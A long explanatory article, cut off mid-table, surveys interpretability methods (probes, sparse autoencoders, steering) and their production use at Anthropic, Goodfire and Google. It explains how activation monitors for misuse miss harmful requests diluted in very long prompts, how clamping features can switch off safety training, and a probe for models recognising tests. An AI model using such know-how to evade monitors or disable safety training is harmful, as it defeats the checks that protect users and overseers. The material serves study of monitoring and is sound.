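# Interpretability in production language models: what was deployed, by whom, and what stayed in research

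## What interpretability methods read, and what counts as production use

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, this means examining the numbers a model computes to produce each word, and sometimes changing them. It is more common to supervise a model by having a person or a second model read the conversation and decide whether something is wrong with it.

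For some years, interpretability had little to do with commercial systems. According to a 2026 history of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers had early success in 2023 with an artificially simple network of 512 neurons, but were disappointed when they tried the same strategies on real language models. But between 2024 and 2026, developers began to report using interpretability methods on models of commercial size, to screen users' requests and to examine new models before release. How significant those reports are depends on what the methods measure and what a developer means by "deployed".

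### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take Gemma 3 27B, a model with about 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets) which Google DeepMind released in 2025 for anyone to download. Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, printed its structure. A table with 262,208 rows assigns each token a vector of 5,376 numbers, and that vector then passes through 62 layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. In the account of a Gemma 3 layer in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), the result of each step goes on top of what was there before. With some rescaling left out:

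h′ = h + attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + feedforward(h′)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they call its value for one token at one layer an activation. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the 5,376 numbers into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and these scores are used to choose the next token.

For every token, Gemma 3 27B computes 62 vectors, about 333,000 numbers in total, while the reader sees one word or less. To predict well over a whole paragraph, the model has to keep track of quantities that never appear in the text, such as the topic or the likely purpose of a request. The activations follow from the text and the model's parameters, so they contain no extra evidence. But a text classifier, a separate model that judges the conversation from its text alone, would have to work out these quantities again.

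Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes this in human terms, saying that patterns along the lines of "this seems harmful" appear in Claude's activations before the model has formulated a response. That wording goes further than the measurements. Researchers can show that activations correlate with labels, and they have some evidence that the signal differs from the one in the text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared a detector that used activations with two text classifiers. All three had learned from the same kind of data, but the text classifiers agreed with each other more closely than the activation detector agreed with the one with the smaller error. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop abstract, had already reported that activation and text detectors make uncorrelated errors.

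### Reading with a probe

The simplest instrument for reading an activation is a linear probe, a classifier with one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so one can treat p as a probability. Suppose activations had only three numbers, and a probe for the concept "cat" had w = (2, −1, 1) and b = −1. The activation (0.8, 0, 0.35) gives 1.6 + 0 + 0.35 − 1 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.72. The activation (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) gives 0.2 − 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = −1.5, so p ≈ 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the first activation but not the second.

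To set the weights, researchers run the model on labelled conversations, for example harmful and harmless ones, record the activations, and adjust w and b until p is high for one group and low for the other. The model itself does not change. Because a conversation has many tokens, they also need a rule for combining the scores, such as taking the average or the maximum. The choice of rule matters most for very long inputs.

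A probe reproduces the flaws in its labels. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues had GPT-4o write examples to train a probe for conversations that might lead to significant harm. The first batch relied too heavily on particular words, so a probe could have learned those words instead of the concept. The team changed how it generated the examples and filtered out those that a simple word count could classify. Even a good probe, as Astral Codex Ten points out, covers only the contexts its makers thought of, and it explains very little about how the model arrives at an answer.

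### Features, steering and tracing

A probe answers one question that somebody chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a question or labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary:

f = JumpReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc), and x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

The first half, the encoder, computes one score per dictionary item. JumpReLU keeps each score that exceeds a threshold and sets the rest to zero, which leaves a sparse code f, a list of mostly zeros. The decoder then adds up the items with non-zero scores, each weighted by its score. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards the original x and penalises codes with many non-zero entries.

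For example, a dictionary might contain five directions: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0.6, −0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). The encoder measures how far an activation points along each one. For the activation (1.6, 2.0, 1.3), the scores are 1.6, 2.0, 1.3, −0.64 and 2.06. Setting every score below a threshold of 1.7 to zero leaves the code (0, 2.0, 0, 0, 2.06). The decoder then computes 2.0 × (0, 1, 0) + 2.06 × (0.8, 0, 0.6), or about (1.65, 2.0, 1.24), which is close to the original activation but not equal to it. If the fifth direction is active mainly on text about cats, a researcher labels it "cats". A direction in the dictionary, together with its score, is called a feature.

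Real dictionaries are much larger. *HalluSAE* (2026) used a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 37 times as many as there are numbers in an activation, with roughly 31 active at a time in the layers it concentrated on. The dictionary came from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which calls the features only "seemingly interpretable", and a feature's label is a guess made afterwards by a person or another model. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that responded to many kinds of vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. The same history says that attempts to use such dictionaries for practical tasks, such as lie detection, generally failed to beat simpler methods. This is a broad verdict from a secondary source, but it is a good reason to ask whether a plain probe would have done as well whenever a developer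 reports using SAE features.

Researchers can also change activations while the model runs. In steering, they add a multiple of some direction d to the activation, x′ = x + αd, and the remaining layers continue from the altered vector. A negative α suppresses the direction. Subtracting 2.06 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) from the activation in the example gives about (−0.05, 2.0, 0.06), which removes the "cats" part and leaves the "(0, 1, 0)" part intact. Steering needs enough later layers to act on the change. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, steered at layers 9, 17 and 22 but not at layer 29, where preliminary attempts had hardly changed the output.

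Steering could be a product feature, and it is also a way to check what a probe has found. A probe may pick up information that is present in the activations but doesn't affect what the model does. If suppressing the probe's direction changes the model's behaviour, that is evidence that the model was using the information. The evidence is imperfect because concepts overlap, and removing one can damage others that seem unrelated. Tracing, the most ambitious of these methods, tries to reconstruct a whole computation by working out which features at early layers raise or lower which later ones, and how they lead to the answer. It takes many readings and interventions for a single prompt, so it is much better suited to studying individual cases than to screening traffic.

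### Why a probe costs little

A text classifier has to process the conversation from the beginning through its own layers, whereas a probe only computes a weighted sum of numbers that the monitored model has already produced and would otherwise discard.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared the computation needed to run a probe with that needed to run a separate model. Each probe weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so a probe on all L layers of a model, each of width d, needs 2Ld operations per token. For 46 layers of width 4,096, this is about 377,000 operations. Running a separate model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many as the probe.

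They wrongly attributed 46 layers and a width of 4,096 to Gemma 3 27B. Ji's printout shows 62 layers of width 5,376. The figure of 46 layers matches the previous generation, Gemma 2 27B, as listed in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025). With the right dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 operations. The other figure in the comparison is correct, since Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) puts the language part of the 4B model at about 3.9 billion parameters. The ratio falls from about 21,000 to about 12,000, but the argument still holds. The example is best taken as an illustration, especially since Anthropic does not publish the dimensions of the models it actually guards.

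Other estimates vary with the size of the text classifier in the comparison. McKenzie and colleagues estimated the saving at six orders of magnitude. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) noted that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. They assumed a probe would add 0.1%, and marked this figure as illustrative because the true value would reveal confidential details.

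All of this requires access to the model's activations. The developer has that access, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. A customer who sends text to a hosted model and gets text back can't see the activations unless the provider offers access.

### Four levels of use

Companies use the words "deployed" and "production-grade" loosely. Four levels of use make the claims comparable.

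A research prototype is a method that works in a study but has no reported part in a product or a release decision, regardless of the model's size. For example, McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on Llama 3.3 70B, a large model, but they used conversations from existing datasets and had no live users.

In a pre-release audit, developers or outside examiners apply the method to a finished or nearly finished model, and the findings inform the decision to release it. The natural place for evidence of this is the system card, where a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. The evidence should name the method and the model, and preferably explain what the developer would have done had the result been bad. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, describes a probe for signs that the model recognised that it was being tested. An audit can affect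 the release of a whole model without examining any user's conversations, so it is a different kind of use from monitoring traffic, and ranking it simply below the next two levels would be misleading.

In a shadow deployment, the method runs on real traffic but nobody acts on the results. Evidence for one consists of a period, a model and a rate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave all three for what they called a shadow deployment. Their system ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 and flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's summary for the general public calls this just "deployment", so someone who read only the summary would place the result a level too high.

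At the remaining level, live deployment, a method runs on real users' traffic and affects what those users receive, for example by triggering a refusal or masking a name. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the deployment of probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. This is the developer's own claim of live use. The published error rates come from test sets the researchers prepared, so they do not establish how well the probes perform in live use.

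Most of the evidence comes from the companies that run the systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* has only Google DeepMind authors, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* has only Anthropic authors. The Anthropic paper was peer reviewed for ICLR 2026, but reviewers can examine a method and an experimental design much more easily than a company's traffic logs. McKenzie and colleagues, most of them at universities and independent institutes, released their code and data so that anyone can repeat the work, but they had no live traffic to report on.

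### What a method has to achieve in practice

A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of a text classifier doing the same job. With both set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe in McKenzie and colleagues' study caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best text-based monitor caught 55%. Both figures probably overstate real-world performance, because GPT-4o supplied the labels and the researchers had removed ambiguous cases, which real traffic is bound to contain. As few as 32 examples from the probe's intended setting noticeably improved it, and combining a probe with a text monitor worked better than using either alone.

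Keeping false alarms low is often the harder requirement, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector with the probe's figures would catch 43 of them and also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations. If every flag led to a refusal, more than 99% of refusals would be mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither their probes nor most of the text monitors could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They recommended a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute screens everything and passes some cases to one that needs more, so that a false alarm at the first stage only uses extra compute. The 0.05% flag rate in Anthropic's shadow deployment would mean 500 flags in the same million conversations. That rate includes justified flags, so the false alarm rate can hardly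 have been higher.

Test results also tend to worsen when the inputs change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts fail on very long ones. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it receives in use. Deliberate attack is the worst case, and Anthropic's publications differ on how well probes withstand it. The public summary states that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than outputs. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that probes might be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model being attacked. Only tests by people who know about the probe and try to evade it can settle this.

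Delay matters because users watch an answer appear word by word. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues pointed out that a probe can score an answer while the model is still producing it, whereas a separate classifier adds a delay of at least one pass through its own layers. A cascade loses some of this advantage, but only for cases sent to the second stage.

Finally, a probe works only with the model it was trained on. Its weights correspond to positions in that model's activations, and in a successor those positions mean something else or the vectors have a different length. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their comparisons with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but the system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to use activations from Sonnet 4.5. A text classifier is easier to move to a new model because its input is still text. Retraining a linear probe takes little compute once the labelled conversations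 exist. Replacing an SAE is harder. Lieberum and colleagues gave the high cost of training a full set as the reason research outside industry had been limited, and someone also has to work out what the new SAE's features mean.

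## Claude 3 Sonnet and Ember: finding features in commercial models and steering with them

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained SAEs on a small one-layer language model. Some of the features they found responded to Arabic script or DNA sequences, and others helped predict common nouns in particular contexts, such as biology nouns after the word "the". Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) recalled in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a major concern at the time was whether the method could feasibly scale to the most advanced models, which it would have to do to be of practical use for safety. They tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, using the same version that customers were using when the paper appeared in May 2024.

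### Training a dictionary on a commercial model

The work was based on two hypotheses. The first is that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. The second, known as superposition, is that these directions are almost but not exactly perpendicular, which lets the network represent many more concepts than an activation has numbers. If both are right, looking at single neurons, the network's individual units, doesn't help much, because each takes part in representing many concepts. An SAE is meant to recover the directions instead.

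Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The training text resembled part of the data from which Claude itself had learned, but it included no images and no conversations in the format of a chat. The training objective was to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

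L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i · ‖d_i‖

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the activation x, f_i is the score of feature i, and ‖d_i‖ is the length of that feature's direction in the decoder. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes high scores, with weight λ.

The example from the previous section shows how the two terms trade off. The activation was (1.6, 2.0, 1.3), and all five directions in the dictionary had length 1. The first three directions reproduce the activation exactly, with scores that add up to 4.9. The second and fifth alone, with scores of 2.0 and 2.06, leave a squared error of about 0.006. With λ = 0.1, the exact version has a loss of 0.49 and the two-direction version, which uses the "cats" direction, has a loss of about 0.41, so training favours the two-direction version. The penalty includes the factor ‖d_i‖ because otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty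 without changing the reconstruction, by halving every score and doubling the length of every direction.

The penalty also causes an unwanted effect called shrinkage, in which training produces scores that are too low. In the example, lowering the score from 2.0 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs.

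They trained dictionaries of three sizes, and counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many entries as the middle one, but only about four times as many useful entries. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in activations from the middle of the model, leaving up to about a third unexplained.

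OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 in June 2024. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues removed the penalty that causes feature scores to shrink. Their encoder instead keeps a fixed number of the highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero, which guarantees a short description. The GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were both research prototypes, even though the models were commercial. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful.

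### Labelling and testing the features

To label a feature, Templeton and colleagues collected passages that activated it and had a Claude model propose an explanation. To check a label, they gave Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, about 1,000 passages with the feature's activity marked. Opus rated each passage from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text that activates it). They did this for four features with straightforward meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Ratings were high when the features were strongly active, but the match was looser when they were weakly active. At weak activity, the bridge feature also responded to other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transport infrastructure responded to instructions about which through-holes to use for certain parts.

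These ratings measure how often a label is right when the feature is active, but not how often the feature is active when the concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to measure. In their one basic check, the bridge feature was the most active feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. The missing measurement matters more to anyone who wants to use a feature as a detector, because it would show how many cases the detector misses.

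The four features were not a representative sample, so the researchers also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Opus wrote an explanation of each one, then used it to predict where that feature or neuron would be active in new text. On average, its predictions were significantly more accurate for the features. The features also did not simply duplicate individual neurons, since for 82% of those examined, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature.

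The team's most careful investigation was of a feature for errors in code. The feature was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program and on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence, which ruled out a general typo detector. It also responded to divisions by zero and invalid inputs, which contain no misspelling. The team concluded that it represented a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not every kind.

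Coverage was a bigger problem than labelling. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the data. They estimated that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. They thought finding all the features in every layer would take much more computation than training Claude had. These gaps matter for safety because the concepts an auditor most wants to find may be rare. However, the model can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining others, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

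### Steering with a feature

Steering with a dictionary starts with choosing a feature, and the simplest way is to give the model a relevant phrase and see which features are active. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature was the one for that bridge, followed by one for the word "bridge" in several languages. The most active features often relate to punctuation or grammar, so the researchers used sets of prompts and kept only features that were active on every relevant prompt and none of the others.

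How strongly a feature activates is also a poor guide to how much it influences the model's output. Templeton and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal affected the answer most. A quick mathematical estimate of each feature's effect on the next word identified eight of those ten influential features. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows why anyone trying to change a model's behaviour should test a feature and not just read its label.

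The next step is to change the feature's value. The SAE splits an activation into its reconstruction and an error e, the part that the dictionary fails to capture, so x = x̂ + e. The researchers replaced the score f_i with a value c of their choice and left everything else alone, including the error. This amounts to:

x′ = x + (c − f_i) · d_i

In the running example, the "cats" feature has a score of 2.06. Fixing it at 6, which the researchers call clamping, adds 3.94 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) and gives about (4.75, 2.0, 3.66). On a token unrelated to cats, the score is 0, so clamping adds 6 × (0.8, 0, 0.6). Clamping therefore brings the feature to the same level on every token, whereas adding a constant amount would raise it by the same amount from its original score.

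The model then produces the next token as usual. The researchers made this change at every token in both the prompt and the answer. They measured c in multiples of the highest value the feature had reached in the training data, and usually tried values between −10 and 10. Interesting results typically required values that never occur naturally. The researchers suspected this was because related features are normally active together, and they were changing only one. At extremes such as 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, for example by repeating the same token over and over.

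Clamping showed that features affect the model's output, which labels alone could not show. The model reported an error in a correct program when the code error feature was set to three times its maximum activation. At minus five times that maximum, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output the program would have produced without it. The model identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge feature was set to ten times its maximum.

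A few days after the paper came out, Anthropic let the public try this last example. For 24 hours, visitors to claude.ai could click on a logo of the bridge and talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write one about a car eager to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Simon Willison reported in a blog post, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

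Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor retrained it, and called the method "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. That is a fair description of the intervention, but the resulting behaviour was not precise, because the model mentioned the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant. The demonstration was technically a live deployment, since real users received steered answers. But they had chosen a version that Anthropic presented as a research demonstration and expected to behave oddly, and no service depended on it.

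### Ember: steering as a product

Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, tried to sell steering. It first released a free preview in September 2024 for Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained its SAEs without chat data, but Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports better results from an SAE trained on a million real chatbot conversations. Features from web text were interesting to look at but less useful for steering a chatbot. Goodfire thought this was because the features that control the style of an answer are often active on the special markers that separate the turns of a chat, which web text does not contain.

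The preview also showed that steering with some features changed the output reliably, while steering with others that looked very similar did little or nothing. Goodfire conjectured that the model builds some concepts over several layers, so an intervention at one layer changes only part of the concept and later layers supply the rest. Suppressing a behaviour was often harder than encouraging it. The dictionary contained near-duplicate features, and steering often required changing more than one of them.

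Goodfire launched the commercial version, Ember, as a hosted API on December 23, 2024. It offered Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Because both have open weights, Goodfire could run them itself and give customers access to their activations.

Goodfire's *Quickstart*, a guide for new customers, describes three ways to find a feature. A customer could describe the desired behaviour and let a function called Auto Steer choose the features and their values, search the feature labels by meaning, or supply two sets of texts and ask which features distinguished them. The customer then set a value for the feature, typically between −1 and 1. One example in Goodfire's documentation sets "formal writing style" to 0.5 and "casual writing style" to −0.3. Settings could also depend on the conversation. For example, the model could start talking like a pirate once a feature for whales was active, or stop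 writing if a feature for inappropriate content passed a threshold. Customers could save a set of changes for reuse, and could export feature scores as inputs to a detector. The Japanese company Rakuten, one of the first partners, later did this to find personal data.

Selling access to a model's features carried an obvious danger. Templeton and colleagues had found that clamping a feature for scam emails could make Claude write one, although its training normally prevented that. A customer with access to every feature might be able to switch off a model's safety training without any skill at writing deceptive prompts. According to Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety*, the company removed features associated with dangerous, explicit or malicious content before the launch, and filtered the models' inputs and outputs. It also promoted using Ember to detect attempts to get around the safety training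 and turn up the model's refusal feature in response. Goodfire tested this on prompts from StrongREJECT, a public collection of such attempts, and claimed a drastic improvement with no loss of performance or speed.

To judge steering quality in general, Goodfire asked the model to adopt behaviours such as "talk like a pirate" or sounding melancholy across a range of prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored each answer from 0 to 10 for the behaviour and for relevance. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, which accompanied the free release of Ember's dictionaries in January 2025, explains the scoring but gives no scores. It reports that the SAE for the 70B model worked at layer 50, with an average of 121 features active per token.

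Ember brought steering closer to live deployment than anything before it because any customer could build a service on it, but it is less clear whether customers did. At the launch, Goodfire named Rakuten and two AI safety organisations, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, as users. It said early partners were raising scores on safety benchmarks, extracting scientific knowledge from specialised models, and investigating how a model handles personal data. These uses are mostly research and testing, and none involves a customer sending steered answers to its own users.

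### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Developers can already make a model more formal by prompting it or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. In *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, Goodfire, which sells steering tools, argues that steering has advantages over both. Goodfire says instructions tend to force a binary choice, whereas a feature can be set to any value in between. A company with ten groups of customers could adjust a few values for each group instead of maintaining ten prompts. Unlike fine-tuning, steering needs no training data, and a change is as easy to try as a new prompt. Goodfire accepted that steering would add to prompting rather than replace it, and that a model can learn new facts only through training.

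Its main evidence is a chart of average answer length at different settings of a conciseness feature. The chart supports the claim that steering can be adjusted by degrees, but it gives no reason to prefer steering over prompting, because a prompt can also ask for 50 words or for 200.

Templeton and colleagues had also made a small comparison between steering with features and steering with a direction computed from examples. They took one or two texts that showed a concept and one or two that did not, and subtracted the average activation of the second group from that of the first. This simpler direction worked about as well as the feature in two of seven cases and failed in the other five. The test favoured features, because it included only cases where steering with a feature had already worked. The researchers also said that most applications would have more than a handful of examples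 available, and that simpler methods might then do as well or better.

In October 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic examined the side effects of steering in *Evaluating feature steering*. They adjusted features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias, then tested the model on questions designed to reveal bias and on general knowledge. Within a moderate range, steering could shift the measured bias without much damage to the model's abilities, but outside that range its abilities suffered. Adjusting a feature could also change kinds of bias unrelated to the feature's label. The passages that activate a feature are therefore not enough to predict the effects of turning it up, and a developer would have to test each setting for effects well beyond the intended one.

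In January 2025, a month after Ember's launch, *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, directly compared steering with prompting. They tried to make two small open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, express given concepts in their answers. Prompting worked best, fine-tuning came second, and steering with SAE features was not competitive with either. SAEs also did poorly at detecting whether a concept was present in a text, and simple directions computed from labelled examples did better. These results agree with the verdict on SAEs in Astral Codex Ten's history of the field.

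This result counts against Ember's main selling point. The models tested were much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, and a better dictionary might narrow the gap. The test also favored prompting, since every target was a concept that someone could put into words. But most of what Goodfire advertised, such as concise answers or a company's own tone of voice, is easy to put into words too. The comparison is less relevant to the advantage that Templeton and colleagues considered most important, which is that a dictionary can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. That is more useful to an auditor than to a developer who already knows what the model should do, and Anthropic later used SAE features to examine new models before release.

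### Ember after 2025

Goodfire said in April 2025 that Ember had become a general platform for interpreting many kinds of AI models, and described the original service for Llama as an early application. In December 2025, its testimonials page, *Customer Stories*, still promoted Ember as a way for companies to run AI systems in production. In February 2026, Goodfire added a one-line notice to its older posts saying that its SAE demonstration interface and API were deprecated, meaning it no longer supported them. The notice gives no reason, so attributing the decision to the comparison with prompting would be a guess.

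In 2026, Goodfire offers a different kind of product. The company's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents Silico, a workspace for training and debugging models, with an automated agent that plans and runs experiments. Access is by request. Silico can still decompose a model into features, but Goodfire now emphasises understanding a model and improving it through training. The company has also worked on collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, more than ten times the size of the largest model Ember offered at launch.

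Steering with features is still possible without Goodfire. Anyone who downloaded its dictionaries can use them with Llama on their own hardware. Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability research, also lets visitors experiment with SAEs for open-weight models. The developer dlouapre recommends it as the best starting point for people who want to try steering themselves.

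## Gemini: probes that screen for cyberattack requests

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini only read the model's activations, whereas Ember changed a model's activations to alter its answers. Kramár and colleagues set out to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Developers already train models to refuse such requests, but the researchers thought current training methods were too easy to get around and wanted a separate check on what users ask.

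Cyberattack requests are hard for any detector to identify because they closely resemble legitimate security questions. Someone who asks how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 is probably studying security, and a request to find the weak points in a program may come from the person who wrote it. Legitimate security questions also somewhat resemble ordinary coding questions, which are far more common. A detector that reacts to security vocabulary will flag defenders along with attackers.

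### What Google has disclosed

Kramár and colleagues say that probes are in live use in Gemini and that a Google workstream called Gemini Introspection deployed them.

The researchers do not say which Gemini products or versions have the probes, when the probes went live, or which of the paper's designs, if any, Google chose. One design is called the "selected probe", but the researchers selected it for further experiments and do not identify it as the one in production. They describe a high score as an occasion to "run a misuse mitigation", which could mean a refusal or a closer check, instead of continuing with the answer. They report no figures from live traffic, so nobody outside Google knows how many real prompts the probes flag or how often the flags are right.

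The test results still help explain why a probe that does well in a simple test can fail on the prompts a commercial model receives.

### Why long inputs defeat simple probes

The simplest way to combine a probe's token scores is mean pooling, which averages them:

f = (1/n) · Σ_j w·x_j

Here n is the number of tokens, x_j is the activation for token j, and w is the list of probe weights. A score above zero indicates an attack, and a score below zero indicates a harmless prompt.

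Suppose a prompt contains 99,990 tokens of harmless code and a harmful request of 10 tokens. The probe works well on individual tokens, giving each token of the request +6 and each token of the code −2. The mean is (10 × 6 − 99,990 × 2) / 100,000, or −1.9992, compared with −2 without the request. No practical threshold can separate the two. With only 10 tokens of code, the mean would be +2 and the probe would catch the request. Thirty tokens of code are enough to bring the mean down to zero.

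Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so this is a practical problem. The obvious remedy is to take the maximum instead of the mean. In the example, the maximum stays at +6 however much code surrounds the request.

However, taking the maximum score causes more false alarms on longer prompts, because every additional harmless token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The chance rises to about 59% for a prompt of 900,000 tokens, so a threshold that works on short prompts can be useless on long ones.

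### Probe designs for long inputs

Most of the designs that Kramár and colleagues compared first pass each activation through a neural network with two layers of 100 units, y_j = MLP(x_j). This lets the probe respond to combinations of directions, which a linear probe can't do. The designs differ in how they pool the results.

Attention pooling is a weighted average, in which the probe learns how much each token should count:

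f = Σ_j e^(q·y_j) · (v·y_j) / Σ_j e^(q·y_j)

The learned vector v determines a token's score, and the learned vector q determines its weight. A probe usually has several such pairs, called heads, and adds up their results. Giving the important tokens more weight helps, but not enough when the prompt is very long. Suppose each token of the harmful request has q·y = 5 and each token of code has q·y = 0. Each request token then has about 148 times the weight of a code token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the result is about +2.8, and the probe catches the request. In the prompt of 100,000 tokens, the result is about −1.9, and the probe misses the request because the nearly 100,000 code tokens together have more weight than the 10 request tokens.

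MultiMax drops the average. For each head h it takes the highest token score, and then it adds up the heads:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

The amount of surrounding text no longer dilutes the signal, but the problem with freak scores returns, and each extra head adds another maximum.

The maximum of rolling means is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average over every run of w consecutive tokens and keeps the highest one. For a single head:

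r_t = Σ_j a_j · (v·y_j) / Σ_j a_j, with j running from t − w + 1 to t, and then f = max_t r_t

Here a_j is the attention weight e^(q·y_j). The researchers used windows of 10 tokens and 10 heads. In the running example, the window that covers the harmful request has a mean of +6, however long the prompt is. A single harmless token that happens to score +6 shares its window with nine tokens at −2. If all ten have equal weight, the mean is −1.2, so the probe does not flag the prompt.

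McKenzie and colleagues had already used rolling means without attention, and Kramár and colleagues combined the two. The combination needs little memory on long prompts, because the probe only has to store the last 10 scores and the highest mean so far for each head.

### The test sets and the weights

The researchers trained their probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short, using activations from the layer halfway through the model. They tested the probes on nine sets of prompts, each different from the training data in some way.

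Four sets were harmless. One contained ordinary short prompts, mostly from user traffic with personal details removed. Its training prompts came from one Google product, and its test prompts, all about coding, came from another. Two sets discussed security: one contained single questions chosen by experts, and the other contained synthetic conversations that sounded as if they were leading up to an attack but never did. The fourth contained very long prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made these by surrounding real coding requests with public code on related subjects.

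The other five sets were attacks: short requests, conversations that turned malicious over several turns, requests disguised with publicly known tricks, requests that another model had disguised, and long prompts with a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code.

To compare detectors by a single number, the researchers took a weighted average of the nine error rates:

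weighted error = Σ_i w_i · e_i / Σ_i w_i

A false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. The first weight is so high because attacks are rare, while the last is low because the researchers considered an occasional mistake on a security question acceptable. They also used this formula to choose each probe's threshold, but only with short prompts, so a probe's performance on long prompts depends on whether that threshold still works.

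### What the probes caught and missed

The results bear out both halves of the argument about long inputs:

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
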